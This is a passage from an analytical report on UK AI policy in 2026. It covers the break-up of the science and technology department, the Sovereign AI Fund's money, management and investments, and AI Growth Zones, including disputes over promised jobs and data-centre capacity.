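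Copyright is the largest gap in Narayan's brief, because he lost responsibility for the Intellectual Property Office when Burnham promoted him. Technology companies are in dispute with musicians, writers and publishers over AI training, so the issue concerns both DBIST, as the department for innovation, and DCMS, as the department for culture.

### The government's reasons

Ministers argued that technology should not have its own department. In the fact sheet, the UK government said that "technology and innovation are not separate sectors of our economy" and called them the foundation of future industry, culture and public services. By this reasoning, the people working on them should join the departments responsible for those areas.

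The argument is most persuasive for young companies. A firm that grows out of a university laboratory may need a research grant, then investment, then help with exports. DSIT handled research grants, while the business department had closer links to public investors such as the British Business Bank and the National Wealth Fund. The government wanted DBIST to support a company from the original research until it was large. The case for the new DCMS is also reasonable. Newspapers, broadcasters and social media now compete for the same audience, and the government wanted one department to oversee media, telecoms and online safety.

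This reasoning does not explain what Burnham did with AI. If technology belongs inside ordinary departments, the government might have left health AI to the health department and school AI to the education department, with a small team to advise them. Instead he moved strategy, adoption and AISI to the centre and set up a taskforce. The fact sheet gives a separate reason, the urgency of getting the civil service to use AI, which ministers thought the centre of government could do faster. The government could be right both to spread science and digital policy across departments and to centralise part of AI policy, but it needs to justify each decision separately.

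The main argument for putting this work at the centre of government is that the centre has more authority. DSIT was a new department trying to change how older and larger ones worked, and even Dunlop, who thinks abolishing it was a mistake, accepts that it struggled at first to influence the rest of government. The Cabinet Office works for the prime minister, and other departments find it harder to ignore. Dunlop replies that GDS spent years in the Cabinet Office and struggled to bring about digital transformation from there too. She would have kept DSIT and given it stronger backing from the prime minister.

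The experience of GDS shows that a place at the centre of government is not enough. It may still help, since AI now has a minister at cabinet and, at least for the moment, a prime minister who has made it a priority. But Burnham did not need to move GDS to DCMS to achieve either.

Dame Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons committee, told Times Higher Education in *‘Vital issues’ being missed in post-closure DSIT limbo, say MPs* (2026) that she saw merit in the government's argument for embedding technology across government, but feared that delivery would become fragmented. Nick Hillman, director of the Higher Education Policy Institute, a think tank, wrote in Times Higher Education's *DSIT’s demise need not be a disaster* that he expected limited harm, although he called reorganisations in general "a way of dodging hard policy rather than delivering it."

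Others were more hopeful about the minister than about the structure. Andy Sellars of Cornerstone, which makes chips that use light, told Raconteur that Narayan's appointment could create significant opportunities for the British semiconductor industry, citing Narayan's record on chip policy and an earlier £10m fund. Narayan built that record at DSIT, so it is a weak argument for closing the department.

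### The cost of reorganising departments

When officials change department, someone has to move their computer accounts and files, and often their offices. Pay is a larger problem. Departments set their own salary scales, so people who do similar jobs can arrive in a merged department on different wages, and aligning the scales usually means raising the lower one. Managers also lose time deciding who reports to whom. Dunlop writes that a restructuring can cost hundreds of millions of pounds in total, though this is a general figure and not an estimate for DSIT.

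The Institute for Government has long complained about departmental reorganisations. Hillman quotes its 2010 warning that they were "usually poorly managed" and "always costly". He also compares DSIT with the Department for Innovation, Universities and Skills, which Labour created in 2007 and merged into the business department two years later. He thinks that mergers take years to settle and that the government closed DSIT "just as it was taking off".

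The best evidence on delay comes from the transfer of GDS into DSIT in July 2024. Onwurah's committee found that the move caused operational delays, according to Civil Service World's *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns*, though the committee put part of the blame on shifting priorities. Dunlop also mentions trouble filling senior posts after the move. Two years later, GDS moved again, to a department that had never run it.

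Members of the House of Lords raised concerns about lost time on 21 July, less than a day after the announcement. One called the change a "phenomenal waste of time". Lionel Tarassenko, an independent peer and an Oxford engineering professor, said any such reorganisation would take 12 months, which he called "an eternity in AI". Computer Weekly reported that he compared that period to three generations of the most advanced models and asked for assurances that AISI and the Sovereign AI Unit would keep up their momentum.

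The 12 months are Tarassenko's estimate, and the disruption probably varies a lot between teams. AISI moved whole, with its own staff and director, so its testers could carry on with much the same work under a different department. The move was harder for policy officials, because ministers had to decide where each of them belonged. A few weeks' delay to a strategy paper may not matter, but an investor or data centre developer waiting for an answer can take the money to another country.

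Business groups had made that argument before Burnham acted. In an open letter, techUK and the Startup Coalition, which lobbies for young technology companies, said DSIT gave the industry "a single government partner that understands it". They warned that separating AISI, the Sovereign AI Fund and UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of research, could slow investment in a sector growing by 10% a year, as pharmaphorum's *New UK PM shuts down science and tech department* reported. These groups had an interest in keeping a department devoted to their members, but their worry about dealing with several departments was fair, since the September letter confirmed that they would have to.

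### Focus and coordination

The disruption from the move should fade, but critics also expected splitting up the department to do lasting harm. Dunlop argued that DSIT could consider AI "in the round", together with other new technologies, the infrastructure they need and the government's digital strategy. Three departments now have to agree on matters that one secretary of state used to decide, and each has a wider range of work than DSIT had.

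Onwurah raised the same problem, telling Civil Service World that the departments that took on the work risked becoming overloaded and might not give science and technology enough attention. She also expected the change to draw "time and resources away from important policy work in fast-moving fields". DCMS is the obvious example because, as Koopman noted, it is now responsible for cyber policy and much of the country's digital infrastructure as well as football, gambling, museums and the BBC. Nandy would deal with a serious cyber attack whatever else she had to do, but slower work, such as replacing old government computer systems, is easier to put off.

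Computer Weekly thought the change might have strengthened AI's position, but pointed out that DSIT had done much more than AI. AI probably gained, since AISI and AI strategy moved closer to the prime minister, while cyber security and digital government probably lost by going to a department with many unrelated duties. But these areas are connected, because a government with old software and badly organised data will find it hard to use AI, however much its leaders want to.

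Burnham also abolished the digital and technology cabinet committee, one of the usual means of coordination, when he cut the number of committees and sub-committees from 12 to seven in early September. Cabinet committees are small groups of ministers whose decisions bind the whole government. Research Agenda's *Science committee to go back to its old remit* (2026) reported that no cabinet committee now had a specific brief for science or technology. Reynolds had a seat on a National Security Council sub-committee on resilience, but its subject is much narrower.

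If Haigh wanted GDS engineers for an AI project and Nandy needed them elsewhere, the old committee would have been a natural place to settle the dispute. They could still agree by letter, go to a more general committee or ask Burnham to decide. The AI Taskforce might settle some disputes, but a taskforce does not automatically have a cabinet committee's power to bind departments. If more of these disputes go to the prime minister, AI policy will depend more on how much time he has.

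### Scrutiny by Parliament

House of Commons committees mostly follow the structure of government, so MPs had to reorganise them too. Under changes due for approval on 14 September, the business committee would cover the whole of DBIST. Onwurah's committee would drop "Innovation" from its name and become the Science and Technology Committee. It had previously covered a whole department, but its only official responsibility would now be the Government Office for Science, a small body that advises ministers on science. Research Agenda described this as a return to the position before 2023.

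AISI is in the Cabinet Office, so it is outside the formal remit of both committees. Either can still invite AISI staff to give evidence, but the invitation carries less weight without that remit. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) wrote to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, on 7 September to ask for an urgent meeting. It had first asked in July and received no confirmation until that week. The delay is only weak evidence that the new structure makes AISI harder to question, because the summer holidays account for some of it and the first request may have come before the break-up.

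At the start of August, Onwurah's committee wrote to the three secretaries of state to ask where DSIT's teams were going. According to *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup* (Markson, 2026), she complained that the press had reported the distribution but that it "remains unconfirmed" by ministers. The reply came about five weeks later, in the letter of 8 September.

A week after the letter, on 15 September, the committee held a hearing on the abolition. UK Parliament's *Machinery of government changes* (2026) lists six witnesses in three pairs:

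- **The structure of government:** Simon Kaye of Re:State, a think tank on public services, and Alex Thomas of the Institute for Government.
- **Science:** Alicia Greated of the Campaign for Science and Engineering and Sir Paul Nurse, president of the Royal Society.
- **AI and start-ups:** Laura Gilbert, senior director of AI at the Tony Blair Institute, and Dom Hallas, executive director of the Startup Coalition.

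The MPs planned to ask about AI policy, the new taskforce and the future of UK Research and Innovation. Two of the six organisations had already taken public positions on the break-up. The Institute for Government had opposed it in Dunlop's article, and the Startup Coalition had opposed it in its open letter. No minister was on the list, so the government's case that day was limited to its letter and the July fact sheet.

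### Progress by December

In the September letter, the three ministers admitted that a "small number of policy areas" still had no department and that some staff did not know where they would work. Some corporate functions were also unsettled. They expected to finish the arrangements by the end of the month, according to MLex's *UK govt details unfinished transfers after scrapping tech ministry* (2026). They do not appear to have announced that they met this deadline, or to have published a full list of where the remaining work went.

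The formal changes went through. The UK government's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* page now has only a short notice that the department "existed until 2026", with the names of its three successors, and UK Parliament lists Onwurah's committee under its new title. Narayan also worked across his two departments. In October he announced new cyber defence measures, which came under his Cabinet Office brief, and in December he went to India to promote British AI companies, which is closer to his work at DBIST. The Cabinet Office published the announcement of the India visit, although DBIST is in charge of AI growth. The reason may only be that its press office was available, but a company reading the announcement could reasonably be unsure which department to contact.

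## The Sovereign AI Fund

The Sovereign AI Fund buys small stakes in young AI companies for the British state. It can also give a company time on public supercomputers, a first government contract, and help with visas and data. Liz Kendall launched it in April 2026 with £500m, and by early December it had backed at least 14 companies. It now appears to belong to DBIST.

### Money and management

Shortly before the November 2025 Budget, ministers named James Wise, a venture capitalist, as chair of the new Sovereign AI Unit, which had almost £500m, according to BusinessCloud. The unit first supported research. TechRound's *UK government launch Sovereign AI Unit* mentions computing time for MACE, a Cambridge University model for studying materials, and £8m for OpenBind, a project that collects data on how drugs attach to proteins. Kendall launched the fund itself on 16 April 2026, at an event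 held by the self-driving car company Wayve.

Ministers use "Sovereign AI" for both the unit (the team) and the fund (the money it manages). Officials confirmed the £500m figure in the UK government's launch announcement, *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*. They also described a £282m offer for research and development, which pays for things like datasets. If that is part of the £500m, as seems likely, about £218m remained for shares and everything else. The announcement gave no deadline for the unit to spend the money.

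The October 2026 Budget enlarged the fund, but the government has published two figures for the increase. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) gives £60m, and Koopman (2026), in *Budget 2026*, reported the same sum on the day. A month later, the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund backing British autonomous defence* (2026) gave £140m. Sovereign AI's website now lists the fund's size as "£600M+", which fits the larger figure, since adding £60m to the existing £500m would give only £560m. The Treasury described its £60m as money for direct investment, so the other £80m may be for the fund's other work.

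Wise chairs the fund part-time. ITPro's *UK government targets 'sovereign AI' gains* reported that he would remain a partner at Balderton, a venture capital firm, and that some staff would come from AISI. Joséphine Kant leads its investments. Kendall, the technology secretary, promised in *Tech Secretary launches Sovereign AI* (2026) that an investment committee would choose companies "free from political interference".

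Suzanne Ashman, another venture capitalist, became managing partner in May. She is Tony Blair's daughter-in-law, and her appointment led to questions in Parliament. According to Sovereign AI's *Conflicts of Interest Declaration and Appointment Process of Suzanne Ashman* (2026), she won a five-stage competition with more than 60 candidates, and ministers took no part because it was a civil service post. Narayan gave much the same account in a written answer of 22 May, published in Parallel Parliament's *Sovereign AI Fund* (2026).

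Williamson (2026) reported in *Revealed* on 4 December, citing leaked disclosures, that Ashman still had an interest in companies she had backed in her previous career and stood to profit from three that the fund supports. Venture capitalists often keep such interests when they change jobs, and the leaked documents were declarations of interest. It matters more whether she stayed out of the fund's decisions about those three companies. Wise could face a similar conflict whenever Balderton and the fund consider the same start-up.

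### How the fund supports a company

The fund usually invests between £1m and £10m in return for shares. It invests alongside private investors on market terms, so the state pays roughly what they pay. As Bristows' *State capital meets supercomputing* points out, this differs from a grant because taxpayers should get a return if the company does well. They can also lose the money. Some British founders register their parent company abroad, often to please American investors. Kendall said the fund would pay the legal fees of founders who wanted to "flip" to a British parent company.

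A company can also get up to a million free GPU hours on the public AI Research Resource, equivalent to running 114 GPUs continuously for a year. At the government's quoted price of £36,000 for an Nvidia H100, 114 of them would cost about £4.1m before electricity or staff, so the computing time can be worth as much to a young company as an investment.

In return, the fund often asks for a right of first refusal, which lets it invest in the company's next funding round before the company offers that share to someone else. Kendall said in April that the fund had signed five of these agreements. A company can therefore start with computing time and take public investment later, when the fund's managers know more about it.

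Many more companies want computing time from Sovereign AI than can get it. Its *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports more than 200 applications for over 67m GPU hours, enough to keep about 7,600 GPUs busy for a year. Sovereign AI doubled the supply for start-ups in June. The applications are evidence of a shortage, but it is probably smaller than they suggest, because companies ask for more computing time when it is free.

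The government can also become a company's first customer. In August it opened a scheme worth up to £100m, described in *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*. The first four competitions cover NHS productivity, military AI, more efficient computing and the security of AI agents. Small firms often lose public contracts because they lack the turnover or track record of larger ones. Under the scheme, a start-up with software for scheduling operating theatres could get some of the money upfront and test the product with the NHS. It would keep the intellectual property, so it could then sell the product elsewhere.

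Companies that receive investment get visa decisions within one working day and their first ten visas for research staff free. According to Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment*, the fund also refunds costs such as the immigration health surcharge, and some companies that have only computing time or a contract can claim too.

Finally, the fund provides money for what it calls strategic assets, currently datasets and automated laboratories. A company can build one alone or with universities and other firms. Foreign companies can take part as members of a group, according to the International Trade Administration, the US government agency that promotes exports.

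### How the fund chooses companies

Applicants for computing time must do substantial AI research in Britain. Assessors then consider how much the work matters to British capability, whether the company has a way to grow, how good and ambitious the research is, and whether it needs the amount of compute requested. They also check that applicants comply with the law, including copyright law.

For investments, the managers have published their priorities but no scoring system. Sovereign AI's *Our mission* sets out a policy of concentrating on a few fields where Britain could do well. In May, these were medicine, efficient computing, AI for science, new kinds of model, and safety and governance. The Budget added a sixth, "physical and industrial AI", which includes robotics.

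The company also has to be "anchored" in Britain. When the fund invested in the chip designer OLIX, the UK government's *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips* explained that this could mean having the founders, the leadership, the operating headquarters or much of the staff in the country. Any one of these is apparently enough. For instance, British researchers founded Odyssey, and it got computing time even though it also operates in California.

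### Investments and awards by December 2026

The government does not publish how much it invests in each company, saying the figures are commercially sensitive. The last column of this table therefore shows the whole funding round, most of which normally comes from private investors.

| Date in 2026 | Company | Business | Support | Whole round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 April | Callosum | Software that makes different kinds of chip work together | Equity | Not given |
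| 16 April | Prima Mente | AI models for brain disease | Compute | None |
| 16 April | Cosine | Coding agents for defence and regulated industries | Compute | None |
| 16 April | Cursive | Agents that learn as people use them | Compute | None |
| 16 April | Doubleword | Software for running AI models | Compute | None |
| 16 April | Twig Bio | AI for engineering microbes | Compute | None |
| 16 April | Odyssey | Models that simulate the world | Compute | None |
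| 27 April | Ineffable Intelligence | AI that learns from experience | Equity | $1.1bn |
| By 20 May | Isomorphic Labs | Drug design | Equity | Not given |
| By 30 July | Probably CuspAI | New materials | Equity | Not given |
| 30 July | OLIX | Chips for running AI models | Equity | Nine figures |
| 5 November | Potential Sciences | Chemistry simulations for drug design | Equity and compute | Eight figures |
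| 11 November | Fractile | Chips for AI | Equity | Over £500m |
| 23 November | Agon | Simulated battlefields for testing military AI | Equity | $70m |

The date for Isomorphic comes from Global Government Forum's *UK government announces backing of British AI companies under new sovereign fund* (2026). CuspAI's place in the table is an inference. EMEA Finance's *The UK government bets big on AI* (2026) counted three equity investments on 23 July, and a week later the government called OLIX the fifth. CuspAI is probably the fourth investment, because Williamson's investigation links it to the fund.

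### Ineffable Intelligence

David Silver founded Ineffable after leading work at Google DeepMind on reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trying things and seeing what succeeds. He helped build AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best players at the board game Go. He now wants to build a system that can discover new knowledge through its own experience, relying much less on human writing.

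The UK government's *UK backs company building breakthrough AI that can discover new knowledge* announced the fund's investment on 27 April. *British Business Bank backs UK AI firm with USD $20m* (Bacudo, 2026) put the whole round at $1.1bn, the largest first round any European company had raised. The investors included Sequoia, Lightspeed, Nvidia and Google. The British Business Bank, a state-owned development bank, put in $20m, or 1.8% of the total. If the fund invested £10m, the top of its usual range, that would be about $13.5m, or 1.2%.

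Silver could have raised the money without the government. The fund could add quick visas for researchers, an introduction to public bodies and a reason to stay in London. These may well help a company that has to recruit from a small number of specialists around the world. But a stake of that size would not let ministers stop Ineffable from moving to California or selling itself to one of its American investors.

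### What £500m can buy

Ineffable's single funding round raised more than one and a half times the original £500m fund, and Fractile's raised about as much as the fund. The whole £500m would have bought about 14,000 H100s, roughly a ninth of the number of GPUs that Nvidia promised in September 2025 to deploy in Britain. The fund is therefore too small to pay for a British rival to OpenAI or a large data centre.

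The fund can buy many small stakes. At £10m each, £218m would pay for 21, and a few big successes could cover the losses on the rest, as venture capital normally works. The fund can also make a large difference to a company that needs a few million pounds or a few months of computing time. Potential Sciences, for example, was raising much less than Ineffable and wanted GPUs for its chemistry calculations.

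The European Union's Scaleup Europe Fund, which Bristows uses as a comparison, is worth €5bn, several times as much as the British fund. But it serves 27 countries and is not only for AI. It comes to about €11 per resident, compared with about £7 for the original British fund.

### The arguments for and against

The main argument for the fund is that Britain produces good AI companies and then loses them. Sovereign AI's *From investment to sovereignty* (2026) cites DeepMind and the chip designer Arm as British successes, but says that companies too often have to raise money abroad. Kendall said that founders should "never have to choose between your ambition and your home". Alex DePledge, who advised the previous chancellor on entrepreneurship, agreed that Britain had enough talent but struggled to grow companies to a large size.

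Travers Smith's *Britain's Sovereign AI Bet* traces Labour's approach to an older case for public investment, made by Mariana Mazzucato, an economist at University College London. In *The Entrepreneurial State*, she argued that governments had paid for much of the risky early work behind modern technology while private investors took most of the profit. A fund that holds shares gives the public part of any profit it makes.

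But the fund is badly matched to the problem its managers describe. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, reportedly for about £400m, and could offer the founders far more computing power than they could afford alone. A £10m investment probably wouldn't have persuaded them to refuse the deal. Companies usually need the most money when they are already large, and by then the fund can supply only a small part of it.

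Critics of industrial policy have long objected that governments are bad at picking winners, because officials spend other people's money and ministers dislike admitting failure. Wise's committee and the rule about private co-investors are meant to prevent this. But when Sequoia and Nvidia have already chosen a company, the state is less likely to back a poor one, and its money is also less likely to make any difference.

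The government could have left the choice of companies to private managers, as it sometimes does. For example, Stanciuc (2026), in *Intrepid Growth Partners closes $525m AI fund backed by state money*, reported that the British Business Bank had invested in a private AI fund alongside Temasek, Singapore's state investor, and two Canadian state corporations. Investing this way spreads the risk and keeps officials out of individual decisions, but it gives Britain less say over which companies get the money, and a private manager cannot offer visas or access to a supercomputer.

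### What makes a company sovereign

The fund's managers want British companies to be indispensable in a few areas, which they call a "sovereign edge". They reject a "sovereign wall" around the whole industry, with Britain making everything itself. The International Trade Administration quotes the British government as saying that sovereign AI is "about leverage, not control". Narayan also spoke of leverage when the fund invested in OLIX, saying that "countries that build chips will build leverage".

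By a stricter standard, a sovereign company is one that British people own and control, and few of the country's big AI firms meet it. The Datatech Times' *UK Sovereign AI Unit backs eleven companies with £500m mandate* (2026) reported an analysis of data from Tracxn, which tracks start-ups, in which only three of the ten most heavily funded British firms clearly qualified. The same doubt applies to two companies the fund chose. Isomorphic Labs began as part of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and CapitalG, Alphabet's investment arm, joined Fractile's latest funding round.

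A company can meet one standard and fail the other. Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026) values Fractile at over £5bn, so £10m would buy at most 0.2% of it. If an American company then bought the rest and kept the engineers in Bristol, Britain would still have the jobs and the expertise. But the new owner would have most of the leverage, because it would decide who got the chips and might serve American customers first in a shortage. Ministers would have a better chance of preventing this through the Investment Security Unit, which can examine the sale, than through the fund's shares.

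The leverage standard is more realistic for a country of Britain's size, but it needs a test, because otherwise almost any promising firm with a London office could count as sovereign. The fund's managers could state which foreign customers depend on a company and how easily those customers could switch to another supplier.

### Changes after July 2026

Burnham's government kept the fund and gave it more money. Ministers now describe it as part of "reindustrialisation", and Narayan has become its main spokesman. Its recent investments fit that description. It has backed OLIX and Fractile, which both design chips, and Agon, its first joint investment with the National Security Strategic Investment Fund, which backs technology for defence and intelligence.

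In his case for chips, Narayan said in July that the world market could reach a trillion dollars in the early 2030s and that a 5% share would bring Britain $50bn in revenue. He gave no reason to expect Britain to win 5%, and Nvidia would be competing for the same customers.

The fund appears to have announced no new equity investments between OLIX at the end of July and Potential Sciences on 5 November, while officials were dividing up DSIT. The reorganisation may have slowed the fund, as members of the House of Lords had feared. But the timing of investments depends on when companies raise money, and the managers also launched the £100m procurement scheme in those months. The fund then announced three investments in less than three weeks. For the first, the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI puts cash and compute behind UK startup* (2026) includes supportive statements from Narayan, the science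 minister and Lord Vallance. The company's entire funding round was in eight figures.

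## AI Growth Zones

An AI Growth Zone is a place the government has chosen for large AI data centres. Developers there get help with planning, priority for grid connections and, in some regions, cheaper electricity. The surrounding area gets some public money. Ministers have announced five zones since January 2025, and Narayan took responsibility for them in July 2026. A month later, builders were at work in Lanarkshire and South Wales, but most of the promised capacity had not yet been built.

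### How the government chooses a zone

Councils, mayors, data centre developers and energy companies can all apply. Under the UK government's *AI Growth Zones* (2025), the guidance for applicants, a site must have:

- **Power:** at least 500MW by 2030, backed by a letter from the grid operator or a credible plan to generate electricity on the site.
- **Land:** at least 100 acres that builders can use by 2028.
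- **Planning:** existing permission, or a realistic plan to get it by 2028.
- **Water:** written confirmation from the local supplier that there is enough for 500MW of computers.
- **Local support:** letters from the local council or councils.

The 500MW power requirement is high. By the government's rule of thumb, that much power would run about half a million high-end GPUs, more than four times as many as Nvidia promised for the whole country in September 2025. Computer Weekly's *Data dive*, a survey of British data centres, found hardly any existing sites above 100MW.

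Jobs, training schemes and space for low-carbon generation count in an application's favour, but the guidance does not require them. Officials warned applicants that the government had an "extremely limited" ability to speed up grid connections, and wanted places that already had power. Culham in Oxfordshire, the first zone, had a large spare grid connection because a nuclear fusion experiment there had closed.

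Ministers choose the zones, and applications have no closing date. In November 2025 they announced a Delivery Unit inside DSIT to find and assess sites and investors. The unit would then give each zone an account manager and a taskforce. In September 2026, Dods Political Intelligence's *Do AI Growth Zones Deliver Locally?* noted that the government had still not confirmed which department the unit had moved to.

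### What a zone gets

Developers in a zone normally still have to apply to the local council for planning permission, but the government has tried to make approval quicker and more likely. The UK government's *Delivering AI Growth Zones* (2025) proposed changing national planning policy so that English councils would give the zones significant weight. Ministers also put £4.5m into specialists to advise councils, many of which have little experience of large data centres, and said they would protect land in the zones from other development where necessary.

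If an application gets stuck, the secretary of state can also "call it in" and decide it instead of the council. Developers of the biggest projects in England can bypass the council by seeking consent for them as nationally significant infrastructure. Osborne Clarke's *Planning, AI and cyber rule changes bring new risks* (2026) reported that this route was open by June 2026. The government hoped to cut the time for such decisions from 18 months to 12.

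Each zone initially gets up to £5m to help local firms adopt AI and to support start-ups. English councils could gain much more from business rates, the tax on commercial property. From April 2027 they will keep all the growth in business rates inside a zone for 25 years, which the government estimates at £5m to £10m a year for each finished site. That would total £125m to £250m over the whole period, but councils will get none of this money until the data centre is built.

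Three of the five zones are in Wales and Scotland, where the planning changes and the business rates scheme do not apply. Outside England, the British government could only promise to work with the devolved administrations. In Lanarkshire, its main help has been the promise of cheaper electricity and, eventually, a large loan guarantee.

### The five zones

Most of the planning information in this table comes from *AI Growth Zones UK and their Data Centres* (Pounds, 2026), an August survey for the construction data firm Barbour ABI. The North East totals are from *AI Growth Zones*, a draft encyclopedia entry, and are less reliable. The North Wales jobs figure is from the UK government's *AI Growth Zones to create thousands of jobs*. A dash means that none of these sources gives a figure for the whole zone.

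| Zone | Announced | Investment promised | Jobs promised | Planned power | Built or approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Culham, Oxfordshire | January 2025 | – | – | 100MW, perhaps 500MW later | No planning application for the main data centre by August 2026 |
| North East (Blyth and Cobalt Park) | September 2025 | Up to £30bn | Over 5,000 | 1.1GW over six years | 720MW campus at Cambois, near Blyth, at the outline stage of planning; no application at Cobalt Park by spring 2026 |
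| North Wales (Anglesey and Trawsfynydd) | 13 November 2025 | – | Over 3,400 | – | Outline permission for the £1bn Prosperity Parc on Anglesey; no plans for Trawsfynydd |
| South Wales (Newport to Bridgend) | 20 November 2025 | – | – | 148MW at Bro Tathan; no zone total | Existing Vantage campus at Newport; Microsoft site in Newport under construction; approval for Bro Tathan and outline approval at Bridgend |
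| Lanarkshire | 29 January 2026 | Over £8bn | Over 3,400 | DV1 data centre to grow from 24MW to 40MW; no zone total | DV1 open since 2016; second data centre approved; work under way |

The government puts total investment in the five zones at about £28bn. In January, ministers said the zones were "expected to support" this investment, according to Parallel Parliament's *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone and AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026). By May, Baroness Lloyd of Effra told the House of Lords that companies had "committed" it, though the sum had barely changed (Parallel Parliament, *AI Growth Zones*, 2026). The total cannot include everything in the table, because the North East's £30bn alone is larger. Dods Political Intelligence treats the £28bn as mostly commitments and forecasts, which seems right.

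Planning records give a better idea of progress. Data Centre Review's *AI Growth Zones yet to accelerate planning activity, FOI data suggests* reported figures that the property data firm Search Acumen obtained through freedom of information requests. South Oxfordshire, which includes Culham, granted one relevant permission in 2025, down from five in 2024 and eight in 2023. North Tyneside granted ten, up from four, but many of those projects were already in the planning system before the North East became a zone that September.

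These numbers are too small and the zones too new to prove that the policy has failed. Developers may be preparing applications that no council has seen yet. But Culham had been a zone for 19 months by August 2026 and already had good access to power, so the usual excuse of waiting for a grid connection is weaker there.

South Wales has done better, largely because it already had the biggest cluster of data centres outside London. Nebius, which rents out AI computing capacity, has agreed to install equipment at Vantage's Newport campus, the first commercial commitment announced in the zone. Bro Tathan, one of the approved sites, is in Narayan's constituency.

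Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK* found no planning application and no construction of new data centre capacity at Cobalt Park, which was to host part of Stargate UK.

### Lanarkshire from designation to construction

Lanarkshire is the newest zone, and its progress from announcement to construction is the easiest to trace. It developed around DV1, a data centre that the Scottish company DataVita opened in 2016 at Chapelhall, between Glasgow and Edinburgh. The area also has spare industrial land and more renewable electricity than it can use.

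In the UK government's press release announcing the zone in January 2026, Kirsty McNeill of the Scotland Office said it would have £5m of public money and create more than 3,400 jobs. The Scottish government expected more than £8bn in private investment.

The first large sum came on 18 August, four weeks after Burnham took office. The UK government's *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone secures £300 million investment* describes a financing package for DataVita to expand its DV1 data centre and build a second one. The banks ING, ABN AMRO and Santander lent £252.5m, and the National Wealth Fund, a state investor, guaranteed 80% of it. The Scottish National Investment Bank and Siemens Financial Services provided the rest without a guarantee. If DataVita could not repay the banks that made the guaranteed loans, taxpayers would cover up to £202m of their losses, about two-thirds of the package.

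The guarantee is a subsidy even if the government never has to pay out. Oliver Holbourn, the fund's chief executive, said that private finance could be hard to get for new infrastructure on this scale and that the guarantee gave lenders the confidence to invest.

DataVita's managing director, Danny Quinn, said that "every megawatt is contracted" and that the first facility would be complete by the end of the year. If he is right about the contracts, they probably mattered more to the banks than the project's AI Growth Zone status did.

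Other parts of the announcement were less impressive. Ministers presented Dell's arrival at the zone's innovation park as a source of high-skilled jobs, but Dell was moving its existing Scottish team there. They also mentioned a £543m community fund for things like training, coding clubs and food banks. The fund is nearly twice what DataVita had just raised to build the data centres, so it must depend heavily on later phases.

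The £300m is less than 4% of the promised £8bn. DV1 would have 40MW after its expansion, 8% of the 500MW the guidance requires of a zone, although the second data centre will add to that. Lanarkshire is evidence that projects can get built in a zone, but much weaker evidence that designation was the cause, since DataVita had operated there for a decade and the National Wealth Fund might have backed it anyway.

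### The dispute over jobs

On 9 September 2026 Verdant, an environmental think tank, estimated that all the data centres then planned in Britain would directly employ about 10,400 people. Ministers often cited techUK's earlier projection of more than 40,000 additional jobs by 2035.

Verdant looked at 20 projects whose staffing information was public, using planning applications, company accounts and press releases, and added international comparisons. *Back to reality on datacentres* (Black, 2026) quotes the Guardian's account of the results. Verdant found that existing British data centres directly employed fewer than 4,400 people, or 8.6 per megawatt used, compared with 43.7 in techUK's projections. It expected the new sites to need fewer permanent staff per megawatt, perhaps as few as 1.6, because they would be much larger. It left out construction workers.

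techUK started from averages. According to techUK's *Annex I*, which sets out its method, a member of its data centre council thought a typical site had about 20 staff, while a study of the operator Equinix suggested 88. techUK took the midpoint, 54. It did the same for the size of an average site, using estimates of 5.7MW and 7.0MW. Dividing 54 by the midpoint of 6.35MW gives 8.5 jobs per megawatt, almost exactly Verdant's figure for existing data centres.

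The two organisations roughly agree on how many people work in today's data centres for each megawatt, but techUK then multiplied its figure to include jobs at suppliers and jobs that depend on workers spending their wages. The annex lists multipliers from earlier studies, ranging from 1.45 total jobs for each direct job in a study of Havering, east London, to 22.4 in an American county, but doesn't show which one techUK used. The figure of 43.7 is about five times 8.6, so a multiplier could explain most of the difference.

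techUK and Verdant also disagree about how a site's size affects the number of jobs. techUK assumed that jobs grow in proportion to capacity, and acknowledged this as a limitation. By that method, a 500MW site would directly employ about 4,250 people, compared with 800 at Verdant's lowest rate.

The Cambois project supports Verdant on this point. Its developer plans 720MW, and Dods Political Intelligence reports that 400 full-time jobs are expected on the site, or about 0.6 per megawatt. That is well below even Verdant's lowest figure. The planned investment comes to £25m for each permanent job.

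According to Eastern Eye, techUK replied that it had used established methods and industry data, while the government called the comparison misleading. The government said it ignored the wider value of computing and did not properly distinguish between the power a site could draw and the power it used. The objection about power has some merit, because dividing Verdant's 4,400 jobs by 8.6 jobs per megawatt gives about 510MW, only a third of the capacity that Computer Weekly counted in Britain. But using full capacity would make the number of jobs per megawatt even lower, which would not help the government's case.

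techUK may still be right that data centres support many jobs elsewhere. IET's *UK data centre boom could create just a quarter of promised jobs* reported that planners widely use its jobs-per-megawatt formula, however, and a council deciding on a local site mostly needs to know how many people will work there.

Ministers expected up to 15,000 jobs from the five zones, but when asked to separate construction, permanent and indirect jobs, they replied that they had made no specific assumptions about the type or location of the indirect ones. Foxglove (2026), a campaign group that investigated the figures with the Financial Times, said the figures came from sources with a financial interest in building data centres. Rural campaigners in Scotland suspected that officials had added temporary and indirect jobs to the permanent ones, then assumed each of these would create up to six more. The government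 replied that this "fundamentally misrepresents" how it counts jobs on major projects, according to Newswav's *Ministers accused of using ‘hugely inflated’ jobs figures for data centres*.

Evidence from the United States is also discouraging. CITP's *Mapping the UK’s data centres build out* cites research on about $10bn of data centre deals in which public authorities gave up at least $811m in tax for an estimated 837 permanent jobs, or nearly $1m per job. In the English zones, by contrast, developers still pay business rates, and the council keeps the money. That revenue gives an English council a stronger reason to want a data centre than the jobs do.

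### The dispute over capacity

By spring 2026, Computer Weekly had concluded that Britain would probably fall short of the 6GW of AI-capable capacity that DSIT had forecast it would need by 2030. It found about 1.6GW operating at just under 190 sites. All the projects with planning consent and a completion date by 2030 would bring the total to 4.9GW.

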